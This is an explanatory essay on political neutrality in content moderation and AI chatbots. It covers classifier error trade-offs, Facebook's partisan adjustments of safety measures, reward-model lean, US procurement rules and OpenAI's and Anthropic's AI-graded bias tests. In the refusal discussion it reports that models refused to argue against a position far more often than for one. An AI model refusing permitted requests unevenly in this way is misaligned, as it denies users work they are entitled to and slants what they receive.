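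Suppose two political groups post 1,000 items each. In Group A, 100 items break the rules, and in Group B, 40 do. In both groups, a classifier catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. It removes 98 items from Group A and about 51 from Group B.

Group A complains that it is losing almost twice as many posts. In response, the company raises the threshold for Group A alone until the classifier catches 40% of that group's violations and wrongly flags 1.2% of its other posts.

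| | Violations removed | Innocent posts removed | Total removed | Violations left up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, shared threshold | 80 | 18 | 98 | 20 |
| Group B, shared threshold | 32 | 19 | 51 | 8 |
| Group A, higher threshold | 40 | 11 | 51 | 60 |

The totals now match, but 60 of Group A's violations stay up instead of 20. A rule-breaking post from Group B is also twice as likely to come down as one from Group A. The company could lower the threshold for Group B instead, but Group B has only 40 violations, so removing 98 of its posts would mean removing at least 58 that broke no rules.

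Better AI does not solve this, because even a perfect classifier would remove 100 posts from Group A and 40 from Group B, a gap of 60 instead of 47. The gap widens mainly because the imperfect classifier missed 20 violations in Group A and only 8 in Group B. The result is the same whichever party is Group A.

Group B had grounds for complaint too, even under the shared threshold. More than a third of its removed posts were innocent (19 of 51), compared with less than a fifth of Group A's (18 of 98). The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that this kind of conflict is unavoidable. Her result, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, is an identity that holds for any classifier:

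false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − false negative rate),

where p is the share of a group's items that break the rules. For Group A, this gives (0.1 / 0.9) × (18 / 80) × 0.8 = 0.02, the 2% in the example. If p differs between two groups, they can't have the same precision and the same rates of both kinds of error. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) gives the only two exceptions, which are equal rates of rule-breaking and a classifier that separates the cases perfectly.

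Each group can therefore cite a correct figure that makes it look like the victim. Real users also complain about different things. *SoK* (2022), a survey of research on content moderation, describes a study in which right-leaning users objected to censorship, while left-leaning users said platforms applied their policies inconsistently.

The example assumes that somebody knows how many posts break the rules, but in practice nobody does. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) examined over 15 years of verdicts from Snopes and PolitiFact and found political asymmetries in what they checked. It could not determine whether the checkers were biased or one side produced more falsehoods, because there is no count of all the false statements people make.

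### Suspensions on Twitter

To find out whether unequal penalties reflect unequal behaviour, researchers need a measure of behaviour that the platform's critics might accept. Mohsen Mosleh of the Oxford Internet Institute and four colleagues tried to provide one in a 2024 paper in Nature. As Mosleh explains in *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024), they sampled 9,000 Twitter accounts that had shared election hashtags in October 2020, half supporting Donald Trump and half Joe Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

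The researchers then looked at the news links these accounts had shared in the month before the election. They chose 60 sites, 20 each from the mainstream, hyperpartisan and fake news categories, and asked eight professional fact-checkers to rate their trustworthiness. Since many conservatives distrust fact-checkers, they also collected ratings from ordinary people, balanced between Republicans and Democrats. By both sets of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites.

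Mosleh and colleagues concluded that a neutral policy against misinformation would still have penalised more Trump supporters, so the gap in suspensions alone is not evidence of bias. They found a similar link between conservatism and low-quality news in seven other datasets from 2016 to 2023, which included data from 16 countries.

The obvious objection is that "low quality" may just mean "conservative". *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, published in Reason, a libertarian magazine often critical of moderation, considers this objection and concludes that the study largely answers it. The balanced panel of 970 people gave fairly high ratings to the New York Post and the Daily Mail as well as The New York Times. The pattern also held when the researchers used only the Republicans' ratings. These results are a strong answer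 to the charge of partisan raters, but a distrusted site can still publish a true story, and people may distrust a site because they have never heard of it.

It is harder to connect the links to the suspensions, because the researchers did not know why Twitter had suspended any particular account. People who share dubious links may also be more likely to send spam or harass others, and Twitter may have been biased as well. The study shows that different behaviour could explain the gap, but the researchers accept that it does not rule out bias. It also cannot reveal intent. The data would look the same if a company had written a rule because it knew which side the rule would hit, then applied it with perfect consistency.

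The timing also matters because the sample covers an election that Trump falsely said he had won, when his supporters had an unusual number of false claims to share. Reason magazine suggests that Democrats probably shared more dubious excuses after Hillary Clinton's defeat in 2016. David Rand, a co-author, said the basic point would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation and lost more accounts.

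Other studies support the general finding with different methods. *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* (2026) cites 2020 research that found moderation was generally unbiased after accounting for hate speech and extremeness, though conservative content could still be removed more often. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) tracked news pages' Facebook posts around the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. In each of five political categories, pages known for misinformation had a larger share of their engagement on posts that were later removed, so politics alone cannot explain the gap. Among slightly left-leaning pages, for example, the share was 2.67% for pages known for misinformation and 0.19% for the others.

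Community Notes on X uses a bridging algorithm that gives both camps a say and fact-checkers no special role. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found that notes flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented among X's users, so their numbers do not explain the difference. Contributors choose which posts to write notes about, and that choice could be partisan. But a conservative who blames fact-checkers for unequal totals would still see unequal totals under this system.

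### How Facebook adjusted the results

Facebook repeatedly had to choose between equal treatment and equal outcomes after the Trending Topics dispute. According to several news reports, its executives weakened or dropped measures because the changes would mainly affect the right.

The first report is also one of the weakest. In November 2016, Gizmodo cited two anonymous sources who said Facebook had reviewed its products that year to remove any appearance of political bias. One of them added that executives had heard about a planned News Feed update that would have identified hoaxes but hit right-wing sites disproportionately, and that Facebook had shelved it. Gizmodo acknowledged that the update might have had other faults.

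Facebook denied that it had built any change and then withheld it because of its effect on one party. A company source told Morning Consult that the project Facebook had dropped was a different one, aimed at clickbait, and that a machine-learning alternative had worked better. Slate advised caution because the claim rested on one unnamed source, as had the same reporter's original story accusing the Trending curators. But Slate also thought Facebook's treatment of Trending Topics made the new claim somewhat more believable. The claim that Facebook shelved the update is best treated as unproven.

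Later reports are better supported. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News as *How conservatives learned to wield power inside Facebook* (2020), describes an internal project that found dozens of pages spreading false news after the 2016 election. Nearly all were based abroad and run for profit, and they leaned clearly to the right. People familiar with a meeting that December said Joel Kaplan, the company's most senior Republican, had objected to removing them all "because it will disproportionately affect conservatives". Facebook quickly removed a few of the worst and left most of the others up.

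Kaplan also argued that conservatives did not regard the pages as fake news and that Facebook needed guidelines it could defend to critics. This is a fair point about procedure, but a much weaker reason for leaving the pages up if they broke rules Facebook already had.

In *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents and interviews, Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) report that Facebook's researchers had found more far-right than far-left accounts and publishers in the United States. They report that even a measure against clickbait headlines therefore reduced the reach of conservative content more than that of liberal content. Policy, legal and public relations staff had to approve every significant new ranking measure of this kind, in a process employees nicknamed "Eat Your Veggies".

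"Sparing Sharing" was one proposal that went through this process. Facebook's ranking gave far more influence to someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts than to someone who interacted with 15. The most active accounts were unusually partisan and sometimes behaved like spammers. The proposal would have reduced their influence, which would have most affected material popular with the far left and the far right. Kaplan worried that it would hurt publishers who simply had enthusiastic followers. Mark Zuckerberg approved the measure but cut its strength by 80%.

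Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the team behind the proposal, is one of the few insiders to speak under his own name. He said that measures like this affected American conservatives more, but that the opposite was true in other countries. If so, a company that weakens a worldwide rule to protect the American right also protects the left in other countries.

The closest match to the altered threshold in the table is a ranking change from late 2017 that reduced how much political news people saw. Gizmodo (2020), summarising another Wall Street Journal report, says executives feared the effect on right-wing sites. Engineers then redesigned the change so that it affected left-leaning sites more than originally planned, and Zuckerberg approved it. Facebook said it had not intended to affect individual publishers.

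Mother Jones (2020), a left-leaning magazine, quotes a former employee who said Facebook had picked it out to "balance the ledger". The magazine's average traffic from Facebook fell by 37% between the six months before the change and the six months after. That figure doesn't show how much the redesign contributed, because the original version would also have reduced traffic to news sites. The magazine is an interested party, but if it is right that executives looked at charts of gains and losses for particular publishers, they knew whom the new version would hurt.

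Facebook disputed some of the other cases. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that policy executives vetoed a tool called "correct the record", which would have told people when they had interacted with false news. Two people familiar with the discussions said the executives feared that the notifications would go disproportionately to people who had shared false news from right-wing sites. The executives also limited an algorithm against "hate bait", posts that provoke many hateful comments, because it would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, who ran the department responsible, replied that the first tool had not worked as well as hoped. He said the second could have punished publishers for their followers' comments or let opponents sabotage a page by filling it with abuse. Both are real design problems, and a measure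 can be technically flawed and also politically risky.

The reports describe different penalties for the same offence in at least one area. A page that received two strikes for misinformation within 90 days was supposed to lose reach and advertising. NBC Bay Area reported in 2020, from leaked material, that Facebook had relaxed this rule for conservative pages, including Breitbart's. Techdirt's *Yes, Facebook Treats Trump Fans Differently* (2020) quotes more of the investigation, which found that employees had deleted some pages' strikes and worried that complaints would fuel allegations of bias.

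Most of these accounts rely on unnamed people, some of whom had lost the arguments they were describing. But several newspapers obtained documents, and Election Law Blog quotes a Washington Post investigation based on accounts from more than a dozen current and former employees. It is reasonably well documented that Facebook considered partisan effects when choosing safety measures, but it is harder to show that those effects determined the outcome in any single case.

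Lindsey Shepard, who helped set up Facebook's approval process, said it came from a reasonable concern that overzealous engineers might let their politics influence the platform. If a rule affects one side more, a company should check whether the rule is badly written or the classifier makes more mistakes about that side. Adjusting the rule until the totals look better skips this check. It also lets senior staff change the algorithm based on which party's publishers will lose, after Facebook had told the public that it was reducing the role of human judgment.

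The adjustments did not end the complaints. Axios' *Facebook can't appease either political party ahead of the election* (2020) describes growing evidence that Facebook had given conservative groups extra leeway, while right-wing politicians kept accusing it of bias. The extra leeway also gave the other side a better-founded complaint.

### Training a model on facts

Similar problems can affect reward models, which are AI graders that score possible answers so that developers can train another model to produce higher-scoring ones. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) asked whether a reward model trained only to prefer true statements would be politically neutral.

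Researchers trained reward models of three sizes on each of four datasets of true and false statements, which covered encyclopedia facts, school science, common misconceptions and very obvious facts. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. The left-leaning statements received higher average scores in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and the gap was usually wider for larger models.

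This was unexpected because the researchers had removed the political content they found in the training data, which made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others. They also checked whether the models were responding to writing style. For example, if false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, a model might score both lower. A simple program that looked only at short sequences of words showed a similar lean on the dataset of obvious facts, so style may explain that result, but it did not explain the results on the other three datasets.

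The results by topic don't fit very well with the idea that the truth leans left. The lean was strong on climate and energy, where established facts bear on the dispute, but it was also strong on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values. It was weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. A statement that unions deserve more power isn't true or false in the way that a statement about the boiling point of water is, so a model that prefers it has learned something other than truth.

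The political statements are another weakness, because an older language model, GPT-3.5, wrote them all and may have expressed one side's views more naturally. The researchers audited the statements but still warned about this risk, and about their American idea of left and right. They also tested reward models, not finished chatbots.

No direct replication has settled the question, but later work addresses parts of it. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) compared language models' answers to a German voting quiz with the parties' positions, and also found that larger models leaned further left. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) objects that tests which force a model to take a side may create the lean they report, since a model that can answer freely may set out several views. Fulay and colleagues did not ask their models to choose, but their pairs contained no balanced statement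 that could have scored higher than both partisan ones.

Hagendorff (2025) goes much further in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*. He argues that any model trained to be honest and harmless must lean left, because honesty means following scientific consensus and harmlessness means avoiding prejudice and exclusion. On this view, correcting the lean makes models worse. The argument about honesty has some force for climate change and vaccines. The one about harmlessness is less convincing, because Hagendorff acknowledges that developers could also have trained models to value loyalty, authority or tradition. The lean would then depend on which values developers chose and would not be inevitable.

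He also attributes the lean mainly to the later stages of training, when developers teach a model how to behave. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, point instead to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Across ten models and 37 languages, they found that texts by far-right and nationalist parties were harder for the models to predict than texts by social democrats, and that later training hardly changed this.

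Lerner and Yvon's standard of fairness, that every party's texts should be equally predictable to a model, is itself a demand for equal outcomes. But their finding that models also tended to translate the less predictable texts less well still matters for content moderation. If a classifier built on such a model also handles one side's language less well, it may make more mistakes about that side. The two-group example assumed that the classifier caught 80% of violations and wrongly flagged 2% of other posts in both groups. A real classifier's rates might differ between the groups, and the company would then be treating them unequally even though it used the same threshold for both.

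### If full neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no system can avoid favouring some political views over others. Their first reason is that every response to a political question takes some position. Moderate views between left and right are also political. Refusing to act helps whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality depends on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares.

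They also think nobody could confirm that a system was neutral. Judging it by its consequences would require knowing all its effects, and judging it by intentions would require reading its makers' minds. Neutrality is also technically difficult because people with opinions write the training data and rate the answers. And since a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, a model that is balanced on average can still give a particular user a slanted answer.

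Writing about the state, the philosopher John Rawls distinguished between neutral procedures, neutral aims and neutral effects. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), he thought no institution could achieve all three together and considered neutral effects plainly impossible. The Facebook reports show one way these kinds of neutrality can conflict, because executives who wanted a more even effect on publishers had to consider which party each publisher favoured.

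Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways for companies to approximate neutrality, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree.

| Approximation | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer. | The user learns nothing. |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts but no direct answer. | The choice of facts can suggest a view. |
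| Reasonable pluralism | The model sets out all reasonable views. | Somebody must decide which views are reasonable. |
| Output transparency | The model labels a slanted answer as slanted. | The slanted answer still reaches the user. |
| Uniform neutrality | The model answers alike whoever is asking. | Users have less control over the answer. |
| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a model that shares their views. | No single model treats all views impartially. |
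| System transparency | The company describes the model's overall slant. | The slant remains. |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many models with different slants are available. | Users may find the range of answers confusing. |

Refusal is neutral only if a model refuses both sides equally often, even if it looks like the safest choice to a company that fears accusations. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that models refused to argue against a position 2.86 times as often as they refused to argue for one. Pluralism can cause problems because it treats the sides equally. If one side's sources are less reliable, a model that gives both sides equal space may have to include worse information, which Fisher and colleagues count among the reasons neutrality is not always desirable.

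Their case against perfect neutrality is convincing, but it sets a very high standard. A system can fall short of it and still be much fairer than another, so "neutrality is impossible" is a poor excuse for a large and avoidable slant. Some of the approximations can also be measured. Fisher and colleagues define uniform neutrality as

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L),

which means that the model M should respond to the input x in nearly the same way whether the accompanying information about the user is K or L. In content moderation, a company could submit the same post twice, once from an account that supports each party, and compare the scores. If they matched across many thousands of posts, the company would have good evidence of equal treatment in that respect. Group A would still lose 98 posts to Group B's 51.

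## How do demands for neutral chatbots change who checks them?

A company can check a chatbot for bias by asking about the same topic from opposing political positions and judging whether the answers are equally good. OpenAI and Anthropic now leave most of that judging to AI models. The US government, which wants the chatbots it buys to be neutral, mostly relies on what the companies tell it.

### Raters, principles and AI graders

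People's judgment gets into a chatbot in three main places. One is the rating of answers. Developers show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict their choices. In the usual version, the reward model gives each answer a score, r, that guides the chatbot's training. It estimates the chance that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

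The raters' politics can affect the result even if they all try to be fair. Suppose that 70 of 100 raters lean left and 30 lean right, and that each prefers the answer closer to their own views 80% of the time. The left-leaning answer wins 62% of the comparisons (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), so its score is about 0.49 higher. If the group were evenly divided, the two answers would score the same. Training can exaggerate the difference, because a chatbot that earns more reward for one kind of answer may learn to give it nearly every time.

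People also exercise judgment when they write the principles used to train a model. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some of the "traits" the company has used to train Claude since early 2024. One trait is trying to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Training rewards answers that come closer to the traits.

The third place is the AI grader, a language model that scores another model's answers against written instructions. A human rater could do the same work.

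A company accused of using biased raters has good reason to prefer principles and AI graders. It can publish its principles for critics to read, which it can't do with a rater's thoughts. An AI grader has no party membership and applies the same wording to every answer. The Army Corps of Engineers found fixed methods attractive for similar reasons. But AI graders are also far cheaper than people, which may be enough to explain the preference. Anthropic says it automated its political bias test because manual testing would have taken too much labour at the scale it wanted, and it does not mention any complaint about its raters.

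The people who write the principles still have a lot to decide. One of the traits Anthropic specifies for Claude is avoiding partisan stances on complex issues where it believes "reasonable people can disagree", so the training has to convey which issues those are. Another is not taking sides on subjects including abortion, gun control and immigration. Adding vaccine safety to that list would have produced a different chatbot. The company also chooses the test questions, the grader's instructions and the pass mark.

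This gives a few people a great deal of influence, as happened when programmers took over from officials at the Dutch student grants office. But outsiders can read a published principle and argue with it, which they could never do with thousands of separate ratings.

### The order against "woke AI"

President Trump signed an executive order on 23 July 2025 that made neutrality a condition of selling language models to the US government. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires agencies to buy only models built according to two principles.

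The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into the model unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

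The order gives three examples of what it is meant to prevent. An image generator changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. Another model would not produce images celebrating white people's achievements, but did for other races. A third said that a user should not "misgender" somebody even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first example is a plain factual error, and the second is a failure of equal treatment that an ordinary test could detect. But DEI is the only ideology the order names, and its definition includes disputed ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model that presented the evidence for those ideas fairly might satisfy the order's first principle and still look suspect under the second. The two principles could also conflict because reward models trained only to prefer true statements have tended to lean left.

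The ban on built-in judgments covers only intentional choices, so a lean that a model picked up from its training text may not count. Under the order, suppliers should also be able to comply by disclosing their system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot before any user writes), their specifications or their test results. To that extent, the government is asking companies to be open about their judgments, which is easier to check than whether they have made any.

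Andrew Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, objects in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration has not explained how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid censorship. He writes that technology executives will effectively decide the models' political leanings until somebody develops better measures.

### What suppliers must show

The White House budget office turned the order into instructions for agencies on 11 December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats the two principles but leaves out the reference to DEI. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. They must put the principles into new contracts for language models and, where practicable, into existing ones. The requirements are not binding for national security systems, though the memorandum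 encourages agencies to apply them there.

An agency must get enough information from the supplier to decide whether the model complies. The memorandum sets a minimum and leaves the rest to the agency.

| Evidence | When an agency asks for it | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| A policy on acceptable use, a summary "card" for the model, system or data, user guides, and a way to send feedback | For every language model it buys | Mostly the model's developer |
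| System prompts, training steps that affect accuracy, content filters, and changes made to satisfy foreign regulators | If it decides it needs more | The developer or the firm reselling the model |
| Results of political bias tests and the method used | If it decides it needs more | The supplier |

An official must still judge whether the documents are good enough, but the memorandum does not require anyone in government to read a sample of the model's answers or commission an independent test. An agency that asks only for the minimum need not see any bias test results. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, criticised the memorandum for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for requiring too little scrutiny of existing contracts.

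Government employees who use the models provide another check. Agencies must give them a way to report answers that break the principles, and suppliers must have a way to receive those reports, though a general inbox is enough. These employees see real answers, but they will only report what strikes them as wrong. In an office where most people share the same politics, they may miss a slant that seems natural to them all.

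The light touch has some justification. The order told the budget office to avoid being too prescriptive and to protect sensitive technical data, and most purchasing officials cannot audit a language model. Many also buy through resellers, who may know little about how the developer trained the model. If an agency itself graded answers for ideology, it would come closer to the censorship that worries Hall.

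Agencies should make the documents a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, the supplier then pays for removing the model.

### The government's own tests

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, went further. In March 2026 it published a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It would require suppliers to make "commercial efforts" to follow the two principles and to provide tools that let the government run its own automated tests at any time. These tests could look for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", among other things, and the government could keep its questions and methods secret.

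A revised draft in June was stricter. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, explain that suppliers would now have to "ensure" compliance and could no longer excuse a failure by pointing to the model developer's practices. The draft dropped the mention of DEI but listed ways ideology might enter a model, such as through the choice of training data or the system prompt. The government would have to reveal its tests only if it used bias as grounds for action against a supplier.

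This would have required companies to guarantee that their models passed a test they could not see, on a quality nobody had defined. Secrecy does have one advantage, because a company cannot train its model to pass questions it has never read. In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had major objections to the draft, and that the principles were one point in dispute.

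The version GSA issued in the autumn drops most of the neutrality language. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the ban on embedding partisan judgments is gone and that suppliers must use "reasonable efforts" to make their models accurate and objective on factual questions. But the government kept the right to run automated tests for bias and ideological content, and it can suspend a model at any time. The law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and that formal rulemaking will follow.

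So the duty on suppliers became vaguer, but the government kept its power to test them. Even if a test is automated, officials would still have to write the questions and decide what counts as a failure. That would give them a good deal of say over what neutrality means in practice, and suppliers know little about how they would use it.

The Pentagon issued guidance the day after the clause took effect. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the wording to the risks of a particular purchase. The guidance is mostly templates, including one that tells suppliers which documents to submit. Officials therefore still judge a supplier's paperwork, as they do under the budget office's approach.

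The best-known federal action against an AI company in 2026 was an order for all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, issued after Trump's officials fell out with the company. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* traces the dispute to the Pentagon's demand to be able to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes". The dispute was about permitted uses, so the order is not an example of the government enforcing political neutrality.

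### OpenAI's test of ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, published in October 2025, three months after the order, describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic. On immigration, for example, the neutral version is a question about what part the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. One charged version is a complaint about "racist border militarization", and another is a claim that the country is being invaded, followed by a question about why the army isn't making the borders safer. The other two are milder liberal and conservative versions.

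An AI grader, GPT-5 thinking, marked each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several legitimate views exist
- refusing to answer without a good reason

It then gave the answer an overall score from 0, for no bias, to 1, for extreme bias. Among its older models, OpenAI reports the highest scores for o3 (0.138) and GPT-4o (0.107). Its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. They did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Strongly worded liberal questions biased the answers more than strongly worded conservative questions did.

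OpenAI checked the grader against reference answers its own staff had written to illustrate the company's standards of objectivity. Even these did not score zero, which suggests the grader was strict. But the check only shows how well the grader matched OpenAI's idea of objectivity. The company gave no figure for how often the grader agreed with people, from either party or neither. According to OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design*, the company held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups "across the political spectrum", but that is not the same as having them mark the answers.

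OpenAI applied the same method to a sample of real use and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. But most people ask about recipes, code or homework, so nearly all of those responses had no chance to be politically biased. If one response in 1,000 concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones. OpenAI did not publish the share of responses that concerned politics, so readers can't calculate the rate of bias among them.

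### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic followed in November with a test in which it asked each model for help with the same kind of task from two opposing positions, such as arguing for the Democrats' health policy and then for the Republicans'. The test used 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 topics and nine types of task, from persuasive essays to jokes.

The main measure, even-handedness, is close to what earlier sections called equal treatment. A pair passes if both answers are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. A model that wrote three careful paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would do badly. Two other measures recorded how often a model acknowledged opposing arguments and how often it refused to help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers.

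| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt used in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic treats the top four as roughly equal, which seems fair because their scores are so close. GPT-5's lower score is harder to interpret. Anthropic had recently updated Claude's system prompt to tell it to be even-handed, and says such prompts can noticeably change the result. GPT-5 ran without one, so the set-up may account for some of the five-point gap between it and Sonnet 4.5. All the models in both companies' tests date from 2025 or earlier and have newer successors, so the scores are better evidence about the tests than about the chatbots people use now.

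The measure may penalise accurate answers, and more careful testing would not change that. Some prompts are requests for research supporting a position. If the research on a topic mostly favours one side, an accurate model will give that side the stronger answer, and a grader checking for equally strong evidence may mark the pair down. Anthropic also wants Claude to be factually accurate, so somebody has to decide how the grader should treat such cases. The test also weights all topics equally, concentrates on American politics and covers only single replies, though a slant might also build up over a long conversation.

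Fortune (2025) linked the publication to the administration's intensifying campaign against "woke AI". The timing fits, and Anthropic, which sells to the government, had an obvious interest in good scores. Political pressure may explain why Anthropic publicised the work when it did, but it is a weaker explanation for the work itself, because the company had trained Claude on traits of this kind since early 2024 and had reported bias assessments since February 2025, before the order existed.

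### When a model marks its own family

Both tests are partly circular. GPT-5 thinking marked OpenAI's models, including its own answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked Claude.

The simplest worry about a company using its own model as a grader is favouritism, and Anthropic's results show little sign of it. Sonnet 4.5 rated two competitors' models above both Claude models. When Anthropic tried other graders for even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on about 94% of individual pairs and with OpenAI's GPT-5 on about 92%. OpenAI reported no comparable check with another company's model.

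Blind spots that the chatbot and its grader share are harder to rule out. Suppose training had led Claude to treat one party's name for a policy as the neutral term. Claude would use the term in both answers as a chatbot, then pass them as a grader. A voter from the other party might object at once. Anthropic had trained Claude towards its own idea of balance, told it in the system prompt to follow that idea, and then had it judge the result. A high score is good evidence that the training worked by Anthropic's standard, but much weaker evidence that the standard is fair. A grader from another company would only partly help, because the big developers train on much of the same text.

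The 92% agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because graders who pass most pairs will often agree by chance. On average, the six models passed about 90% of the pairs. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so the actual agreement was only a little over halfway between chance and perfect agreement. This estimate is rough, since GPT-5 marked just a sample and may have passed a different share.

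Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains where Claude and GPT-5 disagreed as graders. GPT-5 graded a subsample of 250 prompts, and its results differed most from Claude's on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one merely said that the issue was complicated and people had different views. Claude failed such pairs because that answer had not really done what the user asked. Claude's grading seems better here, but both graders were applying the same instructions. Anthropic learned the reason for the gap only after someone looked through the answers by hand.

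In a similar evaluation with human graders, Anthropic found 85% agreement among them and concluded that models were substantially more consistent. That consistency is useful for judging whether two essays are equally thorough. The advantage is less clear when people disagree because they have different politics, since their disagreement is information about perceived neutrality that a more consistent grader leaves out.

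### What 10,000 Americans thought

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had used human judges instead. In their study, which Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025) summarises, 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments, about 18 each, of answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics. Participants compared two answers at a time without knowing which models had written them.

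People who rated the answers, including many Democrats, thought nearly all the models leaned left. Stanford's business school, where Hall works, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw a left-wing slant in nearly every model's answers. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), they rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted.

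OpenAI's claim of almost no bias came five months later, and the two results could both be true. Westwood and colleagues did their study before GPT-5 existed and looked only at political responses, while OpenAI counted all responses. But the main difference is who judged the answers. OpenAI's grader checked for five faults that the company had defined, while participants in the study could object to an answer for any reason, including its choice of words or the order of its arguments. An answer might avoid all five faults and still strike most readers as left-leaning.

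Anthropic's test matches public opinion in one respect, with Gemini at the top and GPT-5 well below it. The match is encouraging but not conclusive, because the model versions and questions were different.

People's impressions are also an imperfect standard, since a reader may call an answer slanted because it contains an unwelcome fact. Westwood and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because most of their topics involved trade-offs between values and members of both parties saw the slant. They also caution that perceived slant is only one thing a company or government should consider, which seems right. If Democrats and Republicans both think an answer on gun control favours the Democrats, the developer should explain why.

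In the same study, when the models were instructed to take a neutral stance, their answers expressed more ambivalence and people saw them as more neutral. Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. A company can therefore make its model seem more neutral by adding a sentence or two to the system prompt. This doesn't necessarily make the answers more useful or accurate, and hedging on everything would be a poor way to meet the order's demand for truth.

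### Judging research is a different task

AI graders may do well at comparing two essays for balance and much worse at other kinds of checking. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers compared proposals in pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs and kept only labels the researchers felt strongly confident about.

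The researchers' estimated agreement was 77%, while the model Fable 5 matched their preferences 60% of the time. Guessing would match them 50% of the time. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the 60% is about ten points either way, so the model may have done barely better than guessing.

TASTE concerns research ideas rather than political bias, so a poor score on it doesn't mean that the graders in the other tests were wrong. Those graders had a list of faults to look for and, in Anthropic's case, two answers that should match. No such list exists for a promising research idea, so an expert has to predict whether the work would succeed and whether it would matter if it did. The experts could also be wrong, since their preferences are not a record of which projects later worked. Still, a company that found AI graders reliable on political balance would be unwise to assume they could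 also take over the review of research ideas.

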